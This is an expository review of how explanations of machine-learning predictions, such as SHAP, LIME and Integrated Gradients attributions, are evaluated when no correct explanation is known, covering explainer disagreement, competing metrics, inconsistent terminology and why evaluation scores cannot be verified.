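# Evaluating explanations of AI models when no correct explanation is known

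## Explanations of model predictions and how they are scored

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to show why a model gave a particular output. Many models used for medical diagnosis, lending and fraud detection are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Researchers have built explainers, which are methods that take a trained model and one of its predictions and estimate how much each input contributed. Dozens of explainers exist, and they often give different answers about the same prediction. They are hard to score because for most models nobody has a ground truth, which is a known correct explanation to compare their answers with.

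A case from *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* by Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) shows the difficulty. They took a neural network that predicts diabetes from the Pima Indians dataset, a standard collection of patient records, and ran four explainers on its prediction that one patient was diabetic. The patient was 37, with a glucose reading of 154, a body mass index (BMI) of 31.3, a blood pressure of 72, an insulin reading of 126 and a score of 0.338 for family history of diabetes. These values come from a follow-up on models that predict alike but work differently, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026).

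Plain gradients put the family-history score first. SHAP put glucose first and gave BMI a negative number, which makes it evidence against diabetes. LIME and Integrated Gradients also rated glucose important, but in both of their explanations BMI counted towards diabetes. Those two parted over what counted against it: insulin stood out for LIME, blood pressure for Integrated Gradients. In the charts for SHAP and plain gradients, blood pressure is not even among the labelled features. A doctor who wanted to know whether this patient's weight had raised the predicted risk would get a yes from two tools and a no from a third. (On a test that Rawal and colleagues devised themselves, SHAP comes first of the four and plain gradients last.)

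A model is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_N), one for each feature, and returns an output, which may be a yes-or-no answer or the probability behind it. A feature attribution is a second list of the same length, e = (e₁, …, e_N), in which eᵢ is the importance of feature i to this one prediction. The sign of eᵢ gives the direction of the feature's effect on the output, and the size of eᵢ gives the strength of that effect. An explainer computes e from both x and the model, so e will usually differ between patients, and between models for the same patient.

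All four explainers in the diabetes case are local, meaning they explain a single prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the patterns a model follows in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a rejected loan applicant, who needs the reasons for one decision, and an astronomer, who wants to know which features govern how galaxies form. One kind of explanation cannot substitute for the other. For example, BMI could matter a great deal across all patients and hardly at all for the patient in question.

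### How the four explainers compute their numbers

The plain gradient measures how fast the output would change if one feature changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers by taking the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. This amounts to approximating the network near one image with a linear function and using that function's weights as the explanation. The gradient can miss a feature's contribution where the network's output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although only x could have raised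 the output.

Integrated Gradients is their remedy. The user picks a replacement value for every feature, a neutral starting point such as an all-black image (papers call it the baseline), and the method moves in a straight line from there to the real input. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance that feature travelled:

eᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

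Here x′ is the starting point and F is the model. In the small network above, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of ½ × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction without using the model's internals. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), LIME makes many copies of the input with features switched off at random and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting the number of features to keep the linear model readable. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model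 predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction, reveal the features of the case one at a time, and record how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The size of each change depends on which features were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Eight features can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so practical versions approximate this average. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one removes its complexity penalty and replaces its weighting of the copies with a specific alternative.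 LIME's usual weighting, which they call heuristic, does not produce Shapley values.

Two explanation methods can both be calculated correctly and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a starting point of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between the two points, where x₁ is always the smaller number, so it assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley calculation switches the features to their input values one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. In either order, the output rises only when the second feature is switched, so each feature gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, acknowledged that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

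In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements to choices of this sort that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the prediction with, which path to follow, and which altered inputs count as nearby. In their view, every method relies on such assumptions. Explanations can therefore disagree about the diabetes patient's BMI even if each was calculated correctly, but knowing this does little to help the doctor.

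For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had encountered explainers that disagreed about the same prediction. The data scientists counted it as disagreement when the top features differed, when their order differed, or when a feature's sign flipped. Hardly anyone compared the raw numbers, and 24 of the 25 thought LIME coefficients and Shapley values were not directly comparable, since they are different quantities. By these standards, the explanations in the diabetes case disagree on both the top feature and the sign of BMI. The sample is small and comes from people who use explainers every day, so it is better evidence of what practitioners count as disagreement than of how common disagreement is.

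### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the doctor prefers SHAP's chart to the other three because a doctor would also worry about a glucose reading of 154. The doctor is judging plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Whether the network relied on glucose is a question of faithfulness (also called fidelity or correctness), which is how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two. They describe systems in which a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations to supply a rationale for each decision. The rationale may read well, but nothing guarantees that it matches what the model computed. They worried most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible but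 unfaithful explanation beside it, and takes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

Scoring explanations by how sensible they seem can penalize useful ones. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME then showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class. The word is an absurd reason for calling a post atheist, but that absurdity made the explanation useful because it revealed that the classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the training data.

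Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation's quality. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, also distinguishes faithfulness from people's judgments of quality. It adds that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly. These proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

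### Levels of evaluation and kinds of score

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. The easiest kind to run, which they call functionally grounded evaluation, involves no people. A program computes a score from a formal definition of quality, such as how few features the explanation uses.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with lay people on a simplified task. In one version, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In another, called forward simulation, they see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a third, they identify what change to the input would produce a different output.

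Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanations. It gives the strongest evidence that explanations help, but it also costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim think computed scores are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the quality being scored. For example, a brevity score is of little use until someone has found that shorter explanations help readers more.

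A metric is a procedure that turns an explanation into a quality score. Most metrics in the literature are computed. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) groups them into six families, and later surveys mostly follow this grouping.

| Family | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the features with the largest numbers have the most effect on the model's output |
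| Robustness | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly |
| Localisation | How much of the importance falls inside a chosen region, such as a box around the object in a photograph |
| Complexity | How many features share the importance, fewer being better |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes, as it should, when someone scrambles the model's parameters |
| Axioms | Whether the explainer obeys stated rules, for instance that its numbers add up to the change in output |

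The usual way to measure faithfulness is a removal test, which removes or alters features and records how much the output changes. To measure complexity, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, convert each feature's importance into a share pᵢ of the total and compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. An explanation that gives all the importance to one feature scores 0, one split evenly between two features scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and the maximum for N features is ln N. They leave out localisation because a table of patient records has no regions to point at.

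Only the faithfulness family directly measures whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour. An explainer that returned the same list of numbers for every patient would be perfectly robust, and one that always attributed everything to age would get the best possible complexity score, even though neither used any information about the model. A high score therefore means little unless the reader knows which family of metrics it came from. The names of these families are not quite settled either. The position paper *Bridging the Gap in XAI* by Seth and Sankarapu (2025) describes randomisation metrics partly as a check that explanations stay stable under small perturbations, which most other authors call robustness.

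Seth and Sankarapu argue that the evaluation of explanations is fragmented, subjective and biased, and that this leaves it open to manipulation. Evaluation is fragmented because different papers use different metrics, so readers cannot compare their results directly. It is subjective wherever the result depends on someone's judgement, as when an evaluator must pick a replacement value with nothing to show which is right, or a volunteer rates an explanation out of five. A metric is biased if the way it works favours certain explainers regardless of the model. For example, a removal test may favour LIME if it alters inputs in much the same way as LIME does.

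Manipulation means raising the score without making the explanation more faithful. Seth and Sankarapu note that it can be unintentional. A researcher may try several settings (the choices that must be made before a metric can run) and report the one under which a favoured explainer scores best. A developer may tune explanations to do well on the metric. Some manipulation targets the explanation rather than the score. In fairwashing, a company presents explanations that hide its model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race or sex, and high scores for those explanations help the company hide that reliance.

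## How evaluation differs from paper to paper

Several literature reviews quantify the fragmentation that Seth and Sankarapu complain about. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers on explanation from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found 312 that introduced an explainer and recorded how each explainer was tested.

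Of these 312 papers, 33% offered only a handful of reasonable-looking explanations as evidence. Some 58% reported a quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study (a paper could do both). Only 23% of the user studies, or about 16 papers, involved experts in the field where people would use the model. Practice improved a little over the period, as the share of papers with only examples fell and the share with quantitative evaluations rose, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

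Hand-picked examples are weak evidence, partly because authors can leave out the bad ones. Readers also can't tell just by looking at an absurd explanation whether the explainer failed or accurately described what the model learned, as it did with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

Other papers report much lower figures. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and found human studies in 128 of them, or 0.7%. Most of the gap between 22% and 0.7% probably comes from how the two groups counted. Suh and colleagues divided by every paper that matched their keywords, whether or not it introduced an explainer, and they found human studies only among 253 papers whose wording suggested one. The 22% is the better guide to how people who invent explainers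 test them, at least at selective conferences. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, repeats the figure that only 5% of 381 papers focused on evaluation, but this seems to come from a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada, so it is a poor guide to present practice.

Researchers who do compute a score have many metrics to choose from. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gathered 362 publications that had each proposed a new metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics, more than 400 of them, into 41 groups by what they do. Metrics in the largest group, with 119 publications, compare explanations with reference answers supplied by a dataset. The next largest group, with 75, consists of removal tests that follow the explanation's ranking of the features. The median group has five publications, and eight groups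 have one. These are counts of proposals, so they are weak evidence of how often researchers use a metric. Few of the metrics come with a threshold that separates a good score from a bad one.

### One name for several tests, several names for one property

"Fidelity" is the term that causes the most confusion. Nauta and colleagues use it for agreement between the explanation's outputs and the model's. If a researcher trains a small decision tree to copy a neural network and offers the tree as the explanation, its fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree and the network reach the same decision. Dembinsky and colleagues use the same word for how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. A tree can have perfect fidelity in the first sense and none in the second, because it can copy every decision by a different route. Nauta and colleagues therefore stress that fidelity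 in their sense does not measure correctness. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier, one can construct another that gives identical outputs on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

Papers also define "consistency" differently. Some call an explainer consistent if it returns the same explanation when run twice on the same input, which an explainer based on random sampling may fail to do. Others also require similar explanations for different models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues reject that requirement because two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. An explainer that described both models accurately would then fail the requirement.

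Papers also use different names for the same quality, but this is easier to resolve than the reverse. The table lists the six families of metrics from the previous section beside the terms used in the two large reviews.

| Quality | Six families | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation matches how the model works | Faithfulness | Correctness | Fidelity |
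| Similar inputs get similar explanations | Robustness | Continuity | Continuity |
| The explanation is short | Complexity | Compactness | Parsimony |
| The explanation fits what people expect | Localisation (for images) | Coherence | Plausibility |

Other papers call the second of these qualities stability or sensitivity. "Sensitivity" is especially confusing because researchers also use it for randomisation metrics. They want explanations to change little when the input changes slightly but a lot when the model changes, so a reader who sees only "high sensitivity" cannot tell whether the result is good or bad.

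Researchers have tried to agree on terms. From 30 March to 2 April 2025, a group met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out reusable experiments and standardise evaluation. In *Explainability in Focus*, the seminar's report, Stumpf, Teso and Daly name three challenges: balancing technical criteria against human ones, finding reliable measures for the chosen criteria, and fitting both to the particular use. Timo Speith, a speaker, had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, many of them synonymous or overlapping. Speith also pointed out that studies of understanding differ in whether they test a person's understanding of the explanation, the output or the model, and testing one does not measure the others.

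The participants wanted someone to check that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on users. They called the property being checked "fidelity", meaning that the explanation matches the model's decision process, and advised against "faithfulness" because it suggests belief or trust. Their definition is clear enough, but it directly contradicts Nauta and colleagues' usage, and "faithfulness" remains common elsewhere.

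### Why the tests multiply

Dembinsky and colleagues observe that most metrics are introduced in papers about a new explainer and that authors share no vocabulary for them, so a keyword search finds few. Their database search was designed mainly to find surveys, and only 6 of the 673 articles it returned entered the review directly. They found another 317 publications by following citations. Researchers with a new explainer may well find it quicker to write a test than to look for an existing one.

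A test introduced alongside an explainer tends to favour that explainer. Stefanowski describes this for counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change to the input would have produced a different prediction. Many methods generate these explanations by optimising chosen criteria, and the papers that introduce the methods generally show them outperforming earlier ones on selected metrics. The criteria can conflict. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan, and the applicant could reverse the decision either by earning 12,000 more a year or by earning 4,000 more and borrowing slightly less. The first option scores better on a metric that counts changed features, but the second may score better on one that adds up the size of the changes. Both metrics are used to measure how small a counterfactual change is.

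Evaluation also varies with the type of data. Localisation metrics suit images. For text explanations, researchers often borrow scores from machine translation and summarisation, which count the words and phrases that an explanation shares with one written by a person. For a table of patient records, they might compare two rankings of features. Some of this variation is unavoidable, but researchers also limit some metrics to the kind of data or explanation they were first used on, for no obvious reason. Nauta and colleagues found that researchers checked whether explanations differ between classes only for heatmaps (pictures coloured by the importance of each region), although a list of feature importances could fail in the same way. Of the 41 groups in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, 19 apply to only one type of explanation.

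Researchers often prefer computed scores, largely because they take less time and money than user studies. A program can score thousands of explanations while a user study is still recruiting, and this speed matters because small changes to an explainer's settings can easily produce thousands of versions to compare. User studies are also hard to replicate, and they often depend on online platforms that critics accuse of paying workers badly. Nauta and colleagues report that some researchers also object to user studies on principle, because they think people favour simple explanations that match their expectations. Even so, a computed score cannot replace a test with users when the claim is that an explanation helps them.

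### Evaluation in medicine

Medical papers might be expected to evaluate explanations more strictly, since a misleading explanation could affect a diagnosis. In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues narrowed 5,295 database records to 42 papers, published between 2018 and 2023, in which medical practitioners had assessed explanations. They excluded medical papers without such an assessment, so the 42 are among the more careful.

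In 24 of the 42 papers, practitioners only gave opinions, for example on how useful an explanation seemed, and made no decisions about patients. The other 18 involved decisions on patient data. Most studies had no more than ten participants, who usually saw no more than ten cases each. Sixteen papers assessed a single explainer without comparing it with anything. Twenty-nine papers included no test of statistical significance. None of the studies was pre-registered, which would have meant publishing the plan before collecting the data.

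The reported results were nevertheless mostly positive. Of the 36 papers, 21 found a positive effect, 14 found a mixed one, and one reported a result that was not positive. Papers without a significance test were somewhat more likely to report success (54% against 46%), but with so few papers, that difference could easily be due to chance. The lack of comparisons is a more serious weakness. If ten doctors call a heatmap useful, they may be responding to the accuracy of the prediction beside it, and a study with no second condition cannot rule that out.

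The studies also evaluated different things. Usefulness and the joint performance of doctor and model each appeared in 14 papers and clinical relevance in 13, but the correctness of the explanation appeared in only three. Some questionnaires repeated nearly the same question several times. In one, participants rated whether "the predicted result is reasonable" and then whether its explanation was "clear and reasonable". Babakov and colleagues count both as questions about clinical relevance, although the first is about the prediction, so the answer would be the same if the explanation were wrong.

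### What a reader cannot conclude

Suppose one paper reports a fidelity of 0.9 for a new explainer and another reports 0.8 for a different one. The 0.9 might be the share of the model's decisions that a simple copy reproduces, and the 0.8 might be the correlation between each feature's importance and the change in output when that feature is removed. These numbers measure different things on different scales, so a reader can't tell which explainer is more faithful or how either would have scored on the other test. Even if both papers had used the same formula, the numbers could still differ because of the model, the data or the settings. Each paper therefore shows only that its new explainer scored higher than the others tested in that paper, on that model and data and under that test.

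Two favourable results for an explanation method do not amount to a replication if they come from different tests, as when one paper finds that SHAP is stable and another finds that it is faithful. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Nava Tintarev noted that the field has few replication studies.

Authors could make the comparison easier by reporting more. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, examined eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and drew five recurring faults from them:

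- Authors introduce metrics without declaring which property they are meant to measure.
- They report results without the context in which those results hold, such as the type of model and data.
- Few papers that propose a metric examine how stable its scores are or how much they depend on the settings.
- When metrics disagree, authors rarely acknowledge it or say what the disagreement means.
- Many metrics exist only as definitions, with no code that others could run.

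The first and fourth faults make each other worse. When two metrics rank explainers differently, the disagreement suggests a problem with at least one of them if they target the same property, but not if they target different properties. A reader who does not know which property each metric targets cannot tell which case applies.

### How much of the variety is legitimate

A defender of current practice can reply that explanations have several good qualities and that no single test could cover them. Nauta and colleagues list twelve, some of which conflict. In their example, an explanation that highlights one relevant pixel may be correct but probably leaves out most of what produced the output, while one that highlights the whole image leaves nothing out but probably gives wrong importance scores. A developer looking for a bug and a patient reading a letter can reasonably want different trade-offs.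 Nauta and colleagues accept any trade-off that a paper's authors sufficiently justify, and they suggest reporting the qualities side by side, as on a consumer label, instead of picking an overall winner.

That reply justifies using different tests for different properties, and it can justify using different tests for one property if the data require them. It does not justify using one word for two measurements or leaving the property unnamed. Better reporting would fix those problems, and Gipiškis and Kurasova want to improve reporting with their Evaluation Card, a standard form to accompany each new metric.

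The counts suggest that the variety of tests is only partly due to explanations having many qualities to measure. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted their 400-odd metrics into just seven properties, and many metrics within a group differed only in settings, evaluation set-up or details of the dataset. Another reviewer might group them differently, since counts of properties range from seven to Speith's 250. If authors used many tests because explanations have many qualities, one would also expect each paper to measure several of them. But in the review by Nauta and colleagues, 73 of the roughly 180 papers that introduced an explainer and evaluated it quantitatively measured exactly one property. Often that property was coherence, their word for plausibility, which is not evidence of faithfulness.

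## What it means that there is no correct explanation to compare with

A hospital can check a network's diabetes predictions because it eventually learns which patients had the disease. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that explanations have no such ground truth. But the phrase "no ground truth" covers three problems. Researchers may not have said whether the explanation should describe the data or the model. They may not know how the model works. And even if they know exactly how it works, the question "how important was this feature?" may have several correct answers. Studying the model more closely helps only with the second problem.

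### True to the data or true to the model

Suppose a hospital's table has two columns for glucose, each in a different unit. One network uses only the first column, another uses only the second, and they give every patient the same prediction. An explanation of what a network does should credit the column it uses, but an explanation of what is associated with diabetes in these patients should treat the two columns alike, since they hold the same information.

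*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates these two kinds of ground truth. The first is the set of features responsible for the outcome in the process that generated the data. The second is the set of features that influenced the model's prediction, even if the model relied on a coincidence. LIME was right by the second standard when it listed the word "Posting" for the newsgroup classifier, although the word has nothing to do with atheism.

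Shapley values can describe either the data or the model, depending on how the calculation fills in the features it has not yet revealed. The interventional version draws their values without regard to the features already revealed, while the observational version draws values that usually accompany the revealed ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two on a linear model that predicts death within five years, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. The interventional Shapley values for BMI were zero, but the observational ones were nonzero because people with a high BMI tend to have large waists, so learning someone's BMI changes what one expects the model to predict.

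Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. They simulated this by ranking each applicant's features by Shapley value and setting up to ten of them, in order, to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the model's score falls when the feature is set to the average.

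Their other case is a biologist looking for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. The model is only a means of studying the cancer. Using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to the dropped ones.

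Someone without access to the model may be unable to get attributions that are true to the model. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) built a tool that estimates attributions from only a table of inputs and predictions. Models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, as with the two glucose columns, so the tool cannot recover what a particular model did. Fonseca and Stoyanovich aim instead for attributions that are true to the data.

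### Features that help a model without being informative

The difference between data and model is easy to miss when a feature corrects for an error in another feature. For example, thermometers might each read too low by a different amount, which is printed on the device. The best model of a patient's temperature adds the reading and the printed offset, so a reading of 37.1 and an offset of 1.4 give 38.5. The offset alone can't be used to tell whether the patient has a fever, but the model would be less accurate without it.

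Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. In a linear model, a suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative feature it corrects.

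Haufe and colleagues propose that any feature an explainer marks as important should be statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property. Plain gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all lack it, and each would mark the thermometer's offset as important. Removal tests would not reveal the problem. Predictions get worse when the offset is removed, so the test gives a higher score to an explanation that marks it as important.

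The model does add the offset, which is an obvious reason to think the explainers are right, but Haufe and colleagues answer that it is unclear what "using" a feature means here. If a nurse picks up a different thermometer, the reading and the offset both change but the model's output stays the same. If someone edits only the offset in the patient's file, the output changes. Both descriptions of the model are accurate, but they support opposite answers to whether the offset matters.

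People can draw false conclusions from an accurate attribution. In a hiring model, a non-zero weight on sex might mean that the model favours men, or that it uses sex to correct another feature for a difference between men and women. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a doctor who wrongly dismisses a good model because the explanation gives high importance to a variable known to be unrelated to the disease. The paper concedes that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

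Haufe and colleagues go further and say that explanations need the association property to serve any of their usual purposes, including finding faults in models. That seems too strong. They mention a developer who wants to delete unused features, who would need to know about suppressors because deleting the offset column would ruin the temperature model.

### Why nobody can check the score

Suppose everyone agrees that the explanation should be true to the model. Hedström and colleagues, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that a score for the explanation still cannot be validated, and they call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. Their argument follows the steps that lead to a score:

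1. A model f turns an input x into a prediction ŷ. Test data include the true outcome y, so anyone can calculate the model's error.
2. An explainer Φ turns x, f and ŷ into an explanation ê. Calculating its error would take a correct explanation e, and for a neural network nobody has one.
3. A metric Ψ turns the explanation into a score q̂. To check that score, one would need to know how good the explanation really was, which again requires e.

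Without a correct explanation to compare with, nobody can check the score a metric gives an explanation. If a faithfulness metric gives SHAP 0.8, nobody can tell whether SHAP's explanation deserved 0.8. A second metric doesn't settle this, because the two may rank explainers differently and the scores alone don't show which ranking to trust. In an example with a network that classifies handwritten digits, Hedström and colleagues compared three explainers on two faithfulness metrics, and plain gradients came first on one and last on the other.

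The MetaQuantus paper distinguishes a metric's validity, which is whether it measures what it should, from its reliability, which is whether it gives similar results under similar conditions. The paper's software tests reliability, which doesn't require correct explanations. A metric needs to pass such a test, but passing doesn't show that it is valid, just as a bathroom scale can give consistent readings that are all five kilos too high.

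Hedström and colleagues add that true explanations would require perfect knowledge of the model. In one sense, researchers often have that knowledge already, since they can print every weight of the diabetes network and calculate its output for any patient. But they lack a summary of those calculations that a person could follow, and there may be more than one correct summary.

### When the model is fully known

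For example, a bank's model might approve a loan if the applicant has both a steady job and a deposit, and reject it otherwise. If x₁ is 1 for an applicant with a steady job and 0 for one without, and x₂ records the deposit in the same way, the complete model is f = x₁ × x₂. Its output is 1 (approval) at (1, 1) and 0 for the other three combinations. An approved applicant asks how much the job and the deposit each contributed, compared with having neither.

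| Calculation | Job | Deposit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | How much would the output fall if the applicant lacked only this? |
| Add one feature to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | How much would the output rise if the applicant had only this? |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | ½ | ½ | How should the total rise of 1 be divided between the two? |

The removal numbers are 1 because losing either the job or the deposit turns the approval into a rejection. The addition numbers are 0 because neither is enough for approval alone. The Shapley values are ½ because each adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, and the Shapley value is the average of the two. Only the Shapley values add up to the actual change in output, but that matters only to someone who wants to divide the change between the job and the deposit.

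Researchers use all three calculations. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists them as separate ways to summarise a feature's influence: removing the feature individually, including it individually, and taking its Shapley value. The longer *Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers 26 existing methods and attributes their differences to how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

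In the loan example, the job and the deposit always tie, so the choice of calculation changes only the size of the numbers. In other cases, it can also change which feature ranks first. *Shapley Sets* (2023) discusses f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent and average zero. The Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1. Setting one feature at a time to zero lowers the output by 1, 2 and 2, so x₁ ranks last. Adding one feature at a time to (0, 0, 0) raises the output by 1, 0 and 0, so x₁ ranks first. A metric based on removing single features would penalise a correctly calculated Shapley explanation of this function.

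The scores also depend on the reference point. If the bank compares the approved applicant with someone who has a job but no deposit, the starting point is (1, 0). The job then gets 0 because both people have one, and the deposit gets 1. Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods disagree, the question of which is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which set of rules one prefers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) similarly argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between explanation and model.

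Giving joint credit to features that work together, instead of dividing it between them, can reduce the disagreement. Removing the job and the deposit together lowers the output by 1, and adding them together raises it by 1, so all three calculations give the pair a 1. *Shapley Sets* proposes this kind of joint credit, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a proof that attributions to groups can succeed on simple functions where attributions to single features fail. However, joint credit gives a less detailed answer, which may not satisfy an applicant who asks specifically about the deposit.

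### How often explainers disagree, and what people do about it

Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists to find out what they count as disagreement between explanations, and also measured it with six scores. Four of the scores compare the top features of two explanations. For example, they could compare an explanation whose top three features are glucose, BMI and age, all counting towards diabetes, with one whose top three are glucose, age and BMI, where BMI counts against it.

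- Feature agreement is the share of top features that both lists contain, here 3/3.
- Sign agreement also requires the same sign, which gives 2/3.
- Rank agreement requires the same position in the list, and only glucose qualifies, so it is 1/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position, and is also 1/3.

The other two scores compare how two explainers order a chosen set of features. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both put in the same order.

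"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explainers on models that classify criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On a neural network for the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that they ranked the features in closer to opposite order than the same order. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two explainers have in common, was higher, partly because the comparison used the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the score could not fall below 0.6. For news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement, which counts only shared features in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs. Results for photographs depended on whether the features were regions of the image or pixels. LIME and a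 version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had one of 0.001 over pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises even when we know how the model works. One of the models for defendants was a logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read. On that model, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad but disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The methods split because plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how steeply the output changes, while the other two measure how much of the output the feature's present value accounts for.

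To learn how people resolve disagreements between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to another 25 participants, roughly half from universities and half from industry. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose the SHAP explanation 67% of the times it was offered and the gradient-times-input explanation 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent the method was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Participants who relied on intuition were judging plausibility, and a method's theory does not show that the method answers the question being asked.

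Fourteen participants said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, five described no way of resolving the disagreements, and only two proposed measuring fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but this is 12 people out of 14, so the exact percentage means little.

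### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of explanation methods, using a positive attribution to infer that raising the feature would raise the output can be no better than guessing. People often interpret positive attributions this way.
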